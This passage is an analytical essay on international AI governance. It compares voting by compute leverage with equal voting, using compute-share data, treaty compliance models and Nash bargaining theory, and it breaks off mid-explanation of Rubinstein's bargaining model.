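# Seating by Power or by Moral Equality in Enforceable Global AI Agreements

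## What is being seated, and who is strong in AI

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) need rules about who takes part and how much each participant's vote counts. Suppose a group of states signs a treaty that limits how much computing power anyone may use to train a single AI system. Three years later, better training methods let a developer build a dangerously capable system under the limit, and some members want to lower it. Others have companies with half-finished systems just below the limit and want to keep it where it is. The treaty needs a rule for who decides. It could give every member one vote, or give more votes to the states whose companies train the largest systems.

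A seat is a recognised place as a party to an agreement or as a member of the body that runs it. Voting weight is the share of votes attached to a seat, and voting power is how often that seat's vote changes the result. These can differ greatly. A member with 51 of 100 votes wins every simple-majority vote, so the holders of the other 49 have no voting power. A veto lets one party block a decision alone. Leverage is what a party can gain alone, withhold from others or inflict on them if there is no agreement. The usual measure of leverage in AI is compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run their systems.

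Arguments about seating often treat three decisions as one: who becomes a party, how the parties' votes count, and whose interests the rules must serve. A company could sit beside states, or it could have duties under national law and no seat. The rules can protect people who have no seat, just as the law protects children, who cannot vote in national elections. A council of five states could have a duty to weigh risks to everyone on Earth equally, while a council of 193 states could neglect most of the people they govern. Evidence that only a few powerful states can enforce a limit is therefore relevant to membership and votes, but by itself it does little to settle whom the limit should protect.

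### Who writes the safety specification

The same problem arises in a technical research agenda. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to give quantitative evidence that a system is safe. Their scheme has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, either in every case or with a stated bound on the probability of failure. They argue that testing alone cannot give this assurance because testers can miss serious faults. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

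A proof of this kind is only as good as its specification, which someone has to write. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally settled by "collective deliberation". These criteria can be expressed as a societal risk curve, which sets out how often per year society will tolerate accidents of each size. Such curves are common in nuclear energy and aviation, according to *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for research proposals from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Two countries might draw very different curves for the same powerful AI system. The country whose companies earn the profits might accept an accident that kills a thousand people once in ten thousand years. Its neighbour, which would suffer the accident and earn nothing, might accept one only once in ten million years. Verification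 can show whether the system meets either figure, but not which figure to use.

David Dalrymple (davidad) had earlier sketched a procedure for making such choices in an early draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The aim is a stop-gap AI system that would get the world through the period of greatest danger from AI. An agenda-setting system first helps human representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. Some AI services build the world model, and others help people express what they want in its formal language. A training process then searches for policies (complete plans of action for the AI system) that do well under various weightings of those wants.

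A "bargaining solver" then calculates each policy's utility to each stakeholder, that is, how well the policy serves what that stakeholder wants, and selects a Pareto-optimal one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative would make one stakeholder better off without making another worse off. Several policies can meet this condition. Suppose four policies give two stakeholders utilities of (9, 3), (6, 6), (3, 9) and (5, 5). Only (5, 5) fails, since (6, 6) is better for both. The other three divide the benefits very differently, so the solver needs a further rule to choose among them. One candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal.

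Stakeholders next receive reports on the chosen policy and on where the world is heading without it. They decide whether to deploy it, either by a weighted majority vote or by another method that a weighted majority prefers. The weights must therefore be settled before anything else in the review, including the voting method. davidad does not specify who the stakeholders are or what weights they have. This omission matters a great deal because he suggests that the founding coalition might let the policy run for some decades.

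One phrase in the draft hints at an answer. davidad hopes that switching to his plan will become a strong improvement for every member of an "implementation-adequate coalition", which presumably means a group strong enough to carry the plan out. This standard concerns whether the plan can happen, so the plan could meet it even if the coalition lacked a country too weak to help or hinder it.

In a March 2024 note, davidad said the draft had been made largely outdated by his thesis for Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme he then directed at ARIA, though he still regarded the programme as an open agency architecture in the general sense. The seating problem remained part of this work. ARIA's 2024 call offered £3.4 million to teams from economics, law and the social and political sciences. One of its open problems was which bargaining solutions could best handle irreconcilable differences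 in stakeholders' goals and tolerance for risk. ARIA also hoped that its tools would one day let many parties check AI systems against internationally agreed norms.

The programme has since narrowed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad wrote that advanced models had improved faster than he expected, so a planned strand of machine-learning research no longer seemed worth its cost. Nora Ammann has replaced him as director, and he is now technical adviser. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judged that timely international consensus on "gatekeepers", the systems meant to check other AI systems before deployment, had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools for mathematical proof and their use in cybersecurity, where ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects with £22 million of funding. It is due to finish at the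 end of 2027. The revised thesis still lists how to combine stakeholders' preferences fairly as an open challenge.

### Who holds the compute and the chips

Allocating votes by leverage requires a way to measure leverage. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a digest from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, puts 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Epoch works mainly from customs records, which works because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. The American share is rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site.

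Frontier models, the most capable of their time, come from an even smaller circle of countries. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg found from Epoch's database of notable models that by August 2026 the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated training compute. The two countries are far from equal. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that only three of the more than 60 very large AI data centres running or under construction in July 2026 were in China. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

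How strong China looks depends a good deal on what one counts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) added up the performance of large computing clusters by location, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) sorted chips by the companies that own them.

| What is counted | Date | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute owned by companies | End of 2025 | Over 70% (five largest owners) | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |
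| Compute delivered, by country | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| Supercomputer performance, by location | March 2025 | About 75% | About 15% | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| Number of AI chips | October 2026 | – | About 18% | 何 |

The last row is high because China relies more on weaker chips. The first is low partly because it leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, by the end of 2025. Counting them would raise China's share of the world total, roughly 20 million, from 5% to about 8%. A treaty that tied votes to compute could therefore give China anywhere from 5 to 18 votes in 100, so its negotiators would have strong reason to fight over the definition. The count would also soon be out of date, because the computing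 power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page.

If votes on the treaty council followed these shares, the United States would have 72% and China 10%. Under a simple majority rule, the United States would decide every question alone. Under a three-quarters rule, it could block any decision but would need another 3% to pass one, which either China or a group of smaller holders could supply. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had one vote instead, the United States and China together would have about 1% of the votes.

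Those calculations assume that states hold the seats, but companies own most of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, several times the share of all Chinese companies combined. But ownership is a poor guide to who builds the most capable systems. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI roughly estimates that those two and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, had the use of fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. A rule that seats "the firms with the most compute" would admit Oracle, which mainly rents its AI chips out, and could exclude OpenAI and Anthropic.

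The strong parties in chip production are different. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three critical inputs: advanced silicon wafers, the packaging that joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, supplies the first two for the leading AI chips. *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an unsigned analysis whose figures are best treated as approximate, reports that two South Korean companies have about 88% of the market for high-bandwidth memory. It also reports that the Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe as a whole has only about 5% of global AI compute, so votes in proportion to compute would reflect little of the leverage the Netherlands has from being able to withhold those machines.

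China's position is weaker here than its share of compute suggests. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. American export controls are a large part of the reason. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the chip shortage has increased American leverage because manufacturers cannot expand quickly enough to meet demand. But the United States depends on Taiwan for the same chips, and a party that can withhold something from others may be just as exposed to its own suppliers.

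Most countries appear in none of these rankings. The World Bank estimates that in June 2025 high-income countries had 77% of the capacity in co-location data centres, which rent space to many customers, while low-income countries had less than 0.1%. It also examined 500 high-performance computing systems and found that middle-income countries other than China and India had 1% of their capacity, despite having 48% of the world's people.

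### The two positions

Realists hold that an agreement on the most powerful AI systems will last only if the states and firms with the most leverage get a say in proportion to that leverage. They argue that with a smaller say, these states and firms would stay out or leave, and the limits would not bind the systems that matter most.

Egalitarians hold that every state, or every person, should count equally, because advanced AI endangers people whether or not their country owns any chips. In their view, leverage determines what a party can extract from the others but doesn't entitle it to a larger say.

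## The realist argument, premise by premise

The realist case for seating by leverage runs in four steps:

1. No authority can compel the strongest states.
2. They will therefore join an agreement, and keep to it, only if it is worth more to them than their outside option, meaning what they could really get by staying out or leaving.
3. Only voting weight that matches their leverage can secure this.
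4. An agreement that gives every state an equal vote will therefore either ask so little that it changes nothing, or lose the states it most needs.

The first two steps come from an old debate about arms control and trade and hold up fairly well, but the third does not follow from them.

### No authority above states

*The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer, 1994) calls the international system anarchic, meaning that states have no government above them, not that the world is in disorder. If a state breaks a promise, any punishment is up to other states. Because no state can be sure of the others' intentions, each looks after its own survival and watches its power relative to theirs. Rivals can still cooperate if a deal roughly reflects the distribution of power and eases their fear of cheating, as in the arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet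 Union. Mearsheimer thinks international institutions have little influence of their own, because the most powerful states create and shape them to keep or enlarge their share of power. His view has changed little since. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (Mearsheimer, 2026) describes great-power competition over the past 226 years as endemic to the system.

Nobody can reliably force the United States or China to accept limits on AI, so an agreement that binds them has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it even with no higher authority to compel it. Other states can still put pressure on the strongest ones by withholding trade or supplies. The United States, for example, depends on Taiwan for advanced chips. Such pressure makes staying outside an agreement less attractive, so an estimate of a state's outside option should include it.

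Several agreements may pass this test, and power affects which one states adopt. Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power*, found that states mostly disagreed over which of several Pareto-optimal arrangements to choose for broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing. He explains the outcomes by the states' interests and relative power. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that to cooperate, states nearly always have to bargain first over which agreement to adopt and then enforce it.

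### Why states keep agreements

Joining and complying are separate decisions. A state joins if it expects to do better under the agreement than by staying out. Once inside, it complies if keeping the rules serves it better than breaking them, perhaps in secret. A state may therefore be eager to join an agreement it plans to break.

The realist Hans Morgenthau wrote that states "will keep their bargains as long as it is in their interest". Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, quote this line and reply that neither this claim nor its opposite can be tested statistically. They ask how one would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They prefer to assume that states tend to comply. They argue that recalculating costs and benefits takes up officials' time, so following the rule is the normal course. States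 also need not sign treaties that go against their interests, long negotiations can change what they take those interests to be, and governments feel bound by law. Yet they concede, and a realist would agree, that if violations are endemic, the original bargain probably did not reflect the interests of those living under it.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that high compliance may only show that states choose easy treaties. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100% consider equal cuts. The deeper the cut, the more either country gains by cheating, and the longer the threatened return to high tariffs must last to deter it. A threat of two periods of punishment supports a 5% cut,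 but even a threat to end cooperation permanently supports a cut of only about 37%.

They find the same pattern in real treaties. SALT II, the American-Soviet arms agreement of 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. They also quote the economist Scott Barrett, who judged that the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals may not have achieved much more than states would have achieved without it.

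Habit and legal duty might be enough to make the leading states file reports on their chips. But a halt to the most advanced AI training would require them to give up a great deal that they would otherwise do, and a government seems much less likely to hold back a decisive technology out of habit. The realist premise about compliance is therefore a reasonable approximation for this kind of agreement.

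Fearon shows how power affects the terms a state will keep. In his model two states share a benefit of 1 per year, and one of them receives z. If it cheats, it gets a larger amount a per year until the other state notices, after a delay Δ. Cooperation then ends for good, which costs the cheater c per year. If r is the rate at which the state discounts future payoffs, it keeps the agreement when

z ≥ a − (a + c)e^(−rΔ).

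A powerful state, in Fearon's sense, has a low c because it loses little when cooperation ends. Suppose a is 2 and rΔ is 0.2. A powerful state with c = 0.1 then needs at least 0.28 of the benefit to comply, while a weak state with c = 1 will keep an agreement that gives it nothing. If detection is four times faster, rΔ falls to 0.05 and the powerful state's minimum falls to about 0.002. In this model, more powerful states need a larger share of the benefit to comply, but good monitoring can reduce that share to nearly zero.

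### A race between two states

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply similar reasoning to AI. Two states or blocs have agreed to limit dangerous AI development, and each can either keep the agreement or violate it in secret. When one detects a violation by the other, it drops the limits too, and the two race. The model has four quantities:

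- U(C) is the value to a state of an agreement that both keep. Aarne and Petrie set it at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race and avoiding catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe for both, for example through a war or the loss of control over AI systems. This outcome is worth 0.
- P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins if it was the first to defect, counting only races that avoid catastrophe. Losing is also worth 0.

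Cooperation is stable if neither state expects to gain by defecting first:

U(W) · (1 − P(doom)) · P(W|D) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie's example has U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1. Defecting is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 times the chance of winning, so cooperation holds as long as that chance is below 1/1.35, or about 74%. The figure of 1.5 is a compromise between states that value extra territory and resources in full and states that mostly want to keep what they have. The figure of 0.1 draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. Neither number is firm, and the result depends heavily on both. This table gives the chance of winning below which cooperation is stable:

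| Value of winning, U(W) | P(doom) = 10% | P(doom) = 20% | P(doom) = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 83% | Always stable |
| 2 | 56% | 63% | 83% |
| 3 | 37% | 42% | 56% |

If a race is dangerous enough, even a state that is certain to win it should prefer the agreement. Setting P(W|D) to 1 turns the condition into U(W) · (1 − P(doom)) < 1, which holds when P(doom) is greater than 1 − 1/U(W). Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/U(W), which does not follow from their inequality and is correct only when U(W) is 2. When U(W) is 1.5, the printed threshold is too high, at 67% instead of 33%. When U(W) is 3, it is too low, at 33% instead of 67%, and this error is dangerous because it makes cooperation look safe when it isn't. For example, with a 40% risk of catastrophe, cooperation would be safe in every case according to the printed formula, but a state with more than a 56% chance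 of winning would gain by defecting.

Real states do not have equal chances of winning. Suppose that the leader would win an open race 80% of the time and the laggard 20%, with the other numbers as before. The leader must receive at least 1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08 from an agreement, and the laggard at least 1.35 × 0.2 = 0.27. An agreement worth 1 to each therefore gives the leader slightly less than it needs and the laggard far more. As Aarne and Petrie point out, the laggard could offer concessions. If whatever the laggard gives up is worth the same amount to the leader, a transfer of 0.1 leaves the leader with 1.1 and the laggard with 0.9, and both prefer this to racing. The leader would not need a concession if both sides thought the risk of catastrophe was above one in six, because its minimum would then fall below 1.

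These minimums are enough to get the parties to join, but keeping them compliant may take more, because a secret violator gets a head start. If cheating would raise the leader's chance of winning to 90% and the laggard's to 35%, the minimums rise to about 1.22 and 0.47. Faster detection lowers these minimums, so parties can secure compliance by inspecting each other better as well as by offering each other more.

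The model crudely treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.3, the leader would need at least 1.13 to join and the laggard at least 0.49. The laggard can ask for more when defeat is less bad for it, because its alternative to joining is better.

### From payoffs to votes

These conditions set a minimum for what each party must expect to receive, but they do not specify how it receives it or mention votes. Suppose one treaty gives every member an equal vote, but its text does not restrict the leader's existing AI services and guarantees it a supply of chips, so the leader expects a payoff of 1.15. A second treaty gives the leader 72% of the votes on a council that handles only minor matters, and the leader values its text at 0.95. A leader that needs 1.08 should join the first treaty and refuse the second.

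Votes in proportion to leverage can also fail the realists' own test. If votes were tied to compute and decided by simple majority, China would have no voting power. If China is the laggard in the example, it needs only 0.27, but a 10% vote would not guarantee even that. The agreement might then satisfy the strongest state but drive away the second strongest, whose participation matters just as much to a limit on AI.

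*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that decision-making power reflect "the underlying geopolitical realities". It makes the United States and China the first members of an executive council, although the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. A limit would fail if either country stayed out, which is a reason to protect every indispensable party, whatever its exact share of the world's chips.

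### Decisions that nobody can write down in advance

Realists can reasonably reply that a treaty's text fixes only part of what a state will receive, because the rest depends on later decisions that the parties cannot foresee. Fearon notes that states may want governance structures for unforeseen events, because such events make it unclear what counts as breaking the agreement. AI will produce many such events. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. They expect better algorithms to make systems trained at any given scale more capable, so they let the parties change both limits later. Someone must therefore have the power to change them. A majority of weaker states could promise to use that power fairly, but it could break the promise once the leader had paused its own development. The leader would therefore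 have reason to feel assured only if it controlled the decisions itself.

The value of controlling the council depends on how much the agreement's text leaves for the council to decide. Suppose the text alone gives the leader 1.2, and a hostile council decision would reduce that by 0.3. If the leader puts the chance of such a decision at one in two, it expects 1.05 and stays out. At one in four, it expects 1.125 and joins. If the text caps the possible loss at 0.1, the leader receives at least 1.1 whatever the council does. The realist reply is strong when the council has wide powers and the leader expects it to be hostile, but weak when the council mainly applies rules the parties have already agreed.

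Even where the reply is strong, it supports giving the leader a veto rather than votes in proportion to its leverage. A state that fears harmful decisions needs to be able to block them, and a veto is enough for that. Holding 72% of the votes under simple majority would also let the leader impose decisions on everyone else. A realist could object that a veto doesn't protect the leader against inaction, as when it wants to tighten a limit and the others refuse. Only a controlling share of the votes would solve that problem, but it would leave the other states with the same fear the leader had. A veto also has a serious drawback in AI, because its holder could keep a limit in place long after it had become too lax.

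Scher and colleagues also want few parties to have a say in changing the agreement, so that it can adapt quickly. Speed is a real advantage and a reason to keep the council small, but it does not settle which states should have seats, since five states drawn by lot could meet as quickly as the five strongest.

### Limits, exit rights and payments

The treaty can also reassure a strong state by putting some decisions out of the council's reach. For example, it can state that the council may lower the training limit by no more than half in any year. Aarne and Petrie discuss such rules about future rules for agreements that AI chips would enforce directly. They find them hard to draft, because a ban on rules that disadvantage particular states is hard to define precisely. A simpler version would let the rules become only more permissive. This would protect the leading state from new burdens,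 but it would also stop the council from tightening a limit after better training methods had made it unsafe. Caps on the size of a loss look more promising than lists of forbidden decisions, since the drafters can set a cap without foreseeing what will cause the loss.

Chayes and Chayes describe treaties under which a special majority can change technical regulations for everyone, though each state can often opt out. Such exit rights work well when one state's refusal does little harm to the rest. But if the leading developer could opt out of a limit on AI training, it could build the very systems the limit was meant to stop.

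The right to leave the whole agreement is more useful. A majority that values the treaty has reason not to push the leader below what it could get by leaving, so the leader has influence even if its vote counts the same as everyone else's. But this protects the leader only up to what leaving would be worth at the time. If its chance of winning a race falls from 80% to 60% during a long pause, the value of leaving falls from 1.08 to 0.81.

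In the worked example, the leader needed 0.08 more than an equal agreement gave it. Other states could close that small gap by offering market access, a guaranteed supply of chip-making equipment or to cover a larger share of the cost of inspections. Promises of future benefits raise the same problem of trust as promises to vote fairly, so these states would have to provide some of the benefits in advance or deliver them in stages as long as the leader keeps complying.

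Mearsheimer would add that states care about how their gains compare with their rivals', and money may be poor compensation for a lost military lead. Fearon replies that this concern blocks an agreement only if the parties cannot divide the gains so as to preserve their relative power, and that realists have not explained when that would be the case. His reply is persuasive for commercial losses but weaker for AI systems that might decide a war. A government cannot easily work out what payment would restore the balance of power, so a right to block decisions is hard to replace in those cases.

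### Empty or abandoned agreements

Realists conclude that equal seating produces agreements that are either empty or short-lived. Some history is consistent with this. The United States sponsored more than ten years of United Nations negotiations on the law of the sea, and then a new administration rejected the result. Chayes and Chayes treat this as evidence that power matters a great deal in treaty-making, though they also point out that landlocked and small island states have won real influence in such talks by forming coalitions.

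The shallow treaties in Downs and colleagues are weaker evidence for the realist conclusion than they appear. SALT II had only two parties, both superpowers, and neither had to accept anything it disliked. No small state had a vote, yet the treaty still let both arsenals grow. Downs and colleagues link shallow agreements to weak enforcement, which can occur under any seating rule.

Downs and colleagues also describe a case in which strong states both accepted deeper commitments and gave up control. Under the old world trade rules, either party to a dispute could veto the ruling. When governments founded the World Trade Organization in 1995, they lowered trade barriers further and abolished this veto, so that a ruling would take effect unless every member agreed to reject it. Downs and colleagues believe the deeper commitments would have been impossible without this change. The United States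 later blocked the appointment of judges to the organisation's appeals body. From December 2019 that body could no longer hear new appeals, so a losing party could stall a ruling by filing one. A realist could fairly say that the strongest member had kept its outside option all along, although it had accepted the arrangement for more than twenty years.

States can also fail to reach an agreement at all. Fearon argues that the longer states expect an agreement to last, the more they gain from holding out for better terms. In talks among many states, the risk that the others will go ahead without them discourages most states from holding out, but not a state whose participation is essential. The United States and China are both essential to an agreement on AI, so a dispute between them over seats could delay a limit for years, whatever rule the other states preferred.

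## How bargaining theory turns power into shares

Two parties can both prefer an agreement to none and still disagree about who gets what. Suppose a compute-rich state and a coalition of other countries could together create benefits worth 100 by limiting dangerous AI development and sharing the safe systems. Without an agreement, the state would get 40 and the coalition 10. The state should therefore accept any share above 40 and the coalition any share above 10, which leaves 50 to divide. Bargaining theory tries to predict where they will settle. In its standard model, the state gets a much larger share than the coalition, even though each has one seat and neither can impose anything on the other.

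### Nash's bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people should each expect to gain when they can cooperate in more than one way. He assumed that both are highly rational, know each other's preferences and are equally skilled at bargaining. His model consists of a feasible set, which contains every pair of payoffs (u1, u2) the parties could reach by agreeing, and a disagreement point d = (d1, d2), which gives the payoffs they get if they fail to agree. The payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent how much a party wants each outcome, including gambles between outcomes.

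Nash did not model the offers and counter-offers. He set out conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable agreement should meet:

- The parties do not settle for one agreement if another would make both of them better off.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, both gain the same amount.
- The units and the zero point chosen for a party's utility make no difference to the agreement.
- If the parties would choose some agreement from a large set of options, they would also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.

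Only one rule meets all four conditions. It selects the feasible agreement that maximises

(u1 − d1)(u2 − d2),

the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. When they are dividing a fixed total T, the coalition gets whatever the state does not, so u2 = T − u1 and the product becomes (u1 − d1)(T − u1 − d2). This is zero when u1 = d1, because the state gains nothing, and again when u1 = T − d2, because the coalition gains nothing. It is largest halfway between the two:

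u1 = (T + d1 − d2)/2.

Each party receives its disagreement payoff plus half of what remains. If both would get nothing without an agreement, they split the 100 units equally, 50 each. If their disagreement payoffs are d = (40, 10), 50 units remain, so each gets another 25 and they end up with 65 and 35. Both divisions satisfy the symmetry axiom, which requires equal gains only when the parties' positions are the same apart from the choice of units and zero points.

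Equal gains in this sense depend on a common medium, such as money, that the parties can transfer to each other without loss. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter goods without money. The best exchange raises Bill's utility by 12 and Jack's by 5, but this doesn't show that Bill did better, because the units are arbitrary. If they can also pay each other money, and each values it in proportion to the amount, both make the same profit. The 100-unit example assumes such a medium. Access to AI systems and payments for inspections come fairly close to being one, but military security does not, so the figures here illustrate the theory and do not forecast a real treaty.

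### Threats

The 1950 model assumes that neither party can affect the other's well-being without its consent, but states can. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cover threats. Each party first commits to something it will do if the talks fail. The two threats fix the disagreement point, and the parties then divide the benefits as in the 1950 model.

Suppose the state threatens to cut the coalition off from its cloud computing services. If it did so, the state would lose 5 in sales and the coalition would lose 10, so d would move from (40, 10) to (35, 0). If the coalition believes the threat and agrees, the state's share rises by 2.5 to (100 + 35 − 0)/2 = 67.5, and the state avoids the loss of 5 from carrying out the threat. Only the difference d1 − d2 affects the division, so a threat increases a side's share whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side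 more.

The coalition may have threats of its own. If its members make essential chip-making equipment, they could threaten to withhold it, at a cost of 12 to the state and 3 to themselves. Assuming that the damage from the two threats simply adds up, the results are:

| Who makes a threat | Disagreement point | State's share | Coalition's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (40, 10) | 65 | 35 |
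| State only | (35, 0) | 67.5 | 32.5 |
| Coalition only | (28, 7) | 60.5 | 39.5 |
| Both | (23, −3) | 63 | 37 |

Each side does better by making its threat, whatever the other does, so both threaten and the state ends up with 63. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, point out that the two sides' interests are directly opposed when they choose threats, although both want an agreement. The threats add nothing to the 100 units, but they make failure much worse, cutting the parties' combined payoff without an agreement from 50 to 20.

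These losses depend on trade and politics as much as on compute. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (Kranz, 2026) models a country that threatens a trade crisis to extract a concession. How much it can extract depends on which shortages would hurt each government politically, how reliably third countries could fill the gap, how much the two countries depend on each other's trade, and how strongly each side objects to giving in to coercion. A coalition with a second source of computing power would therefore be hurt less by losing the first.

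Threats can also leave a party worse off than if it had never met the other. Mohseni (2026) makes this point about bargaining between humans and AI systems in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, and it holds for states too. Suppose the coalition had 34 before the state built its AI systems. If only the state makes a threat, the coalition should accept 32.5, because refusing would leave it with nothing. The agreement is peaceful and wastes nothing, but the coalition ends up with 1.5 less than it started with.

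All this depends on whether the other side believes the threat. Once talks have failed, the state would rather keep its 40 than give up 5 to punish the coalition, so the coalition may doubt the threat. If the coalition sees only an even chance of punishment, the expected disagreement point is (37.5, 5) and the state gets 66.25. Binmore and colleagues stress that the theory works only if threats are conditional commitments that a party cannot later revise, and such commitments are hard to make in practice. But states deal with each other repeatedly, and Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts than in Nash's single encounter.

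Commitments that are too firm can prevent agreement. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni considers AI systems that can make credible commitments unavailable to humans. If one system commits to demanding 50% of a resource and the other to demanding 70%, they cannot agree, and each does whatever it planned to do if bargaining failed. The model does not assume that the parties will reach the Nash solution or any other cooperative one. Governments that have publicly promised not to give way could also fail to agree, so the Nash solution is best read as a prediction of how parties divide the benefits if they reach an agreement.

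### Bargaining weights and counting power twice

Nash's symmetry axiom reflects his assumption of equal bargaining skill. According to Anbarci and Sun, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten first proposed solutions without this axiom in 1972. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, then characterised all the solutions that satisfy Nash's other axioms. They maximise

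(u1 − d1)^w × (u2 − d2)^(1 − w),

where w is the first party's bargaining weight, a number between 0 and 1. When the parties divide a fixed total, the first party gets its disagreement payoff plus a fraction w of what remains:

u1 = d1 + w(T − d1 − d2).

With d = (40, 10) and a weight of 0.7, the state gets 40 + 0.7 × 50 = 75 and the coalition gets 25. Power can therefore enter the calculation in two places:

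| Disagreement point | Equal weights | State's weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 50 / 50 | 70 / 30 |
| (40, 10) | 65 / 35 | 75 / 25 |

The lower left cell matters for the bargaining solver in davidad's plan, which would choose a policy for an AI system on behalf of many stakeholders. Equal weights give equal shares only if the disagreement payoffs are also equal. If the disagreement point reflects what each stakeholder could get alone or take from others, the results would favour the strong, even if the designers gave every stakeholder the same weight and described the procedure as equal.

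Designers of AI systems that propose divisions of benefits already have to supply each party's disagreement point and priority weights. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) built one such system in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, and judged it partly by how close its proposals came to the Nash solution. It scored 99.45% on synthetic data, and 54% and 89% on two collections of human negotiations. But a perfect score would show only that the system had applied the formula correctly to the disagreement point it received. Such a system would still give less to a party whose disagreement payoff was low because of a threat.

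The case for extra weight is weakest when it rests on the same leverage that already produced the disagreement point. Suppose that, because of the state's compute, it would get 40 without an agreement and the coalition only 10. If the designers then raise the state's weight from 0.5 to 0.7 because of that compute, they count it twice and move another 10 units to the state.

The realist demand for a share proportional to leverage involves this kind of double counting. If the disagreement payoffs of 40 and 10 measure leverage, dividing the 100 units proportionally gives 80 and 20. Nash's solution with equal weights gives the strong state only 65. To reach 80, it needs a weight of 0.8, which is its share of the combined disagreement payoffs. Bargaining between equally skilled parties therefore favours the strong state, but by less than proportional division would. A realist can reply that the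 strong state has advantages that the disagreement point leaves out. That may be true, but the realist then has to identify those advantages rather than cite the state's compute again.

Double counting can also happen by accident, because an outside observer sees only the final division. A result of 75 and 25 could come from d = (40, 10) with a weight of 0.7, or from d = (50, 0) with equal weights. The economist József Sákovics and a co-author modeled agreements that depend on how a conflict between the parties would turn out, and related each party's power in the conflict to the bias in an asymmetric Nash solution. An analyst might see past agreements divide benefits 65 to 35, assume that both sides would have got nothing without them, and infer a weight of 0.65. If a solver then combines this weight with d = (40, 10), the state gets 72.5, although the power reflected in d already fully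 explained the original 65.

### Patience

A separate weight is justified when a party has an advantage that does not affect its disagreement payoff. In Mohseni's model, for example, bargaining power covers only advantages of this kind, such as patience, commitment and speed of action.

Patience is the best understood of these, thanks to a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Two parties take turns to propose a division, and each rejection delays the benefits by one round. A party's discount factor, δ, is the value it puts today on one unit received a round later, so a more patient party has a δ closer to 1. MIT's *Lecture 15* (2005) gives the share of the party that makes the first offer as

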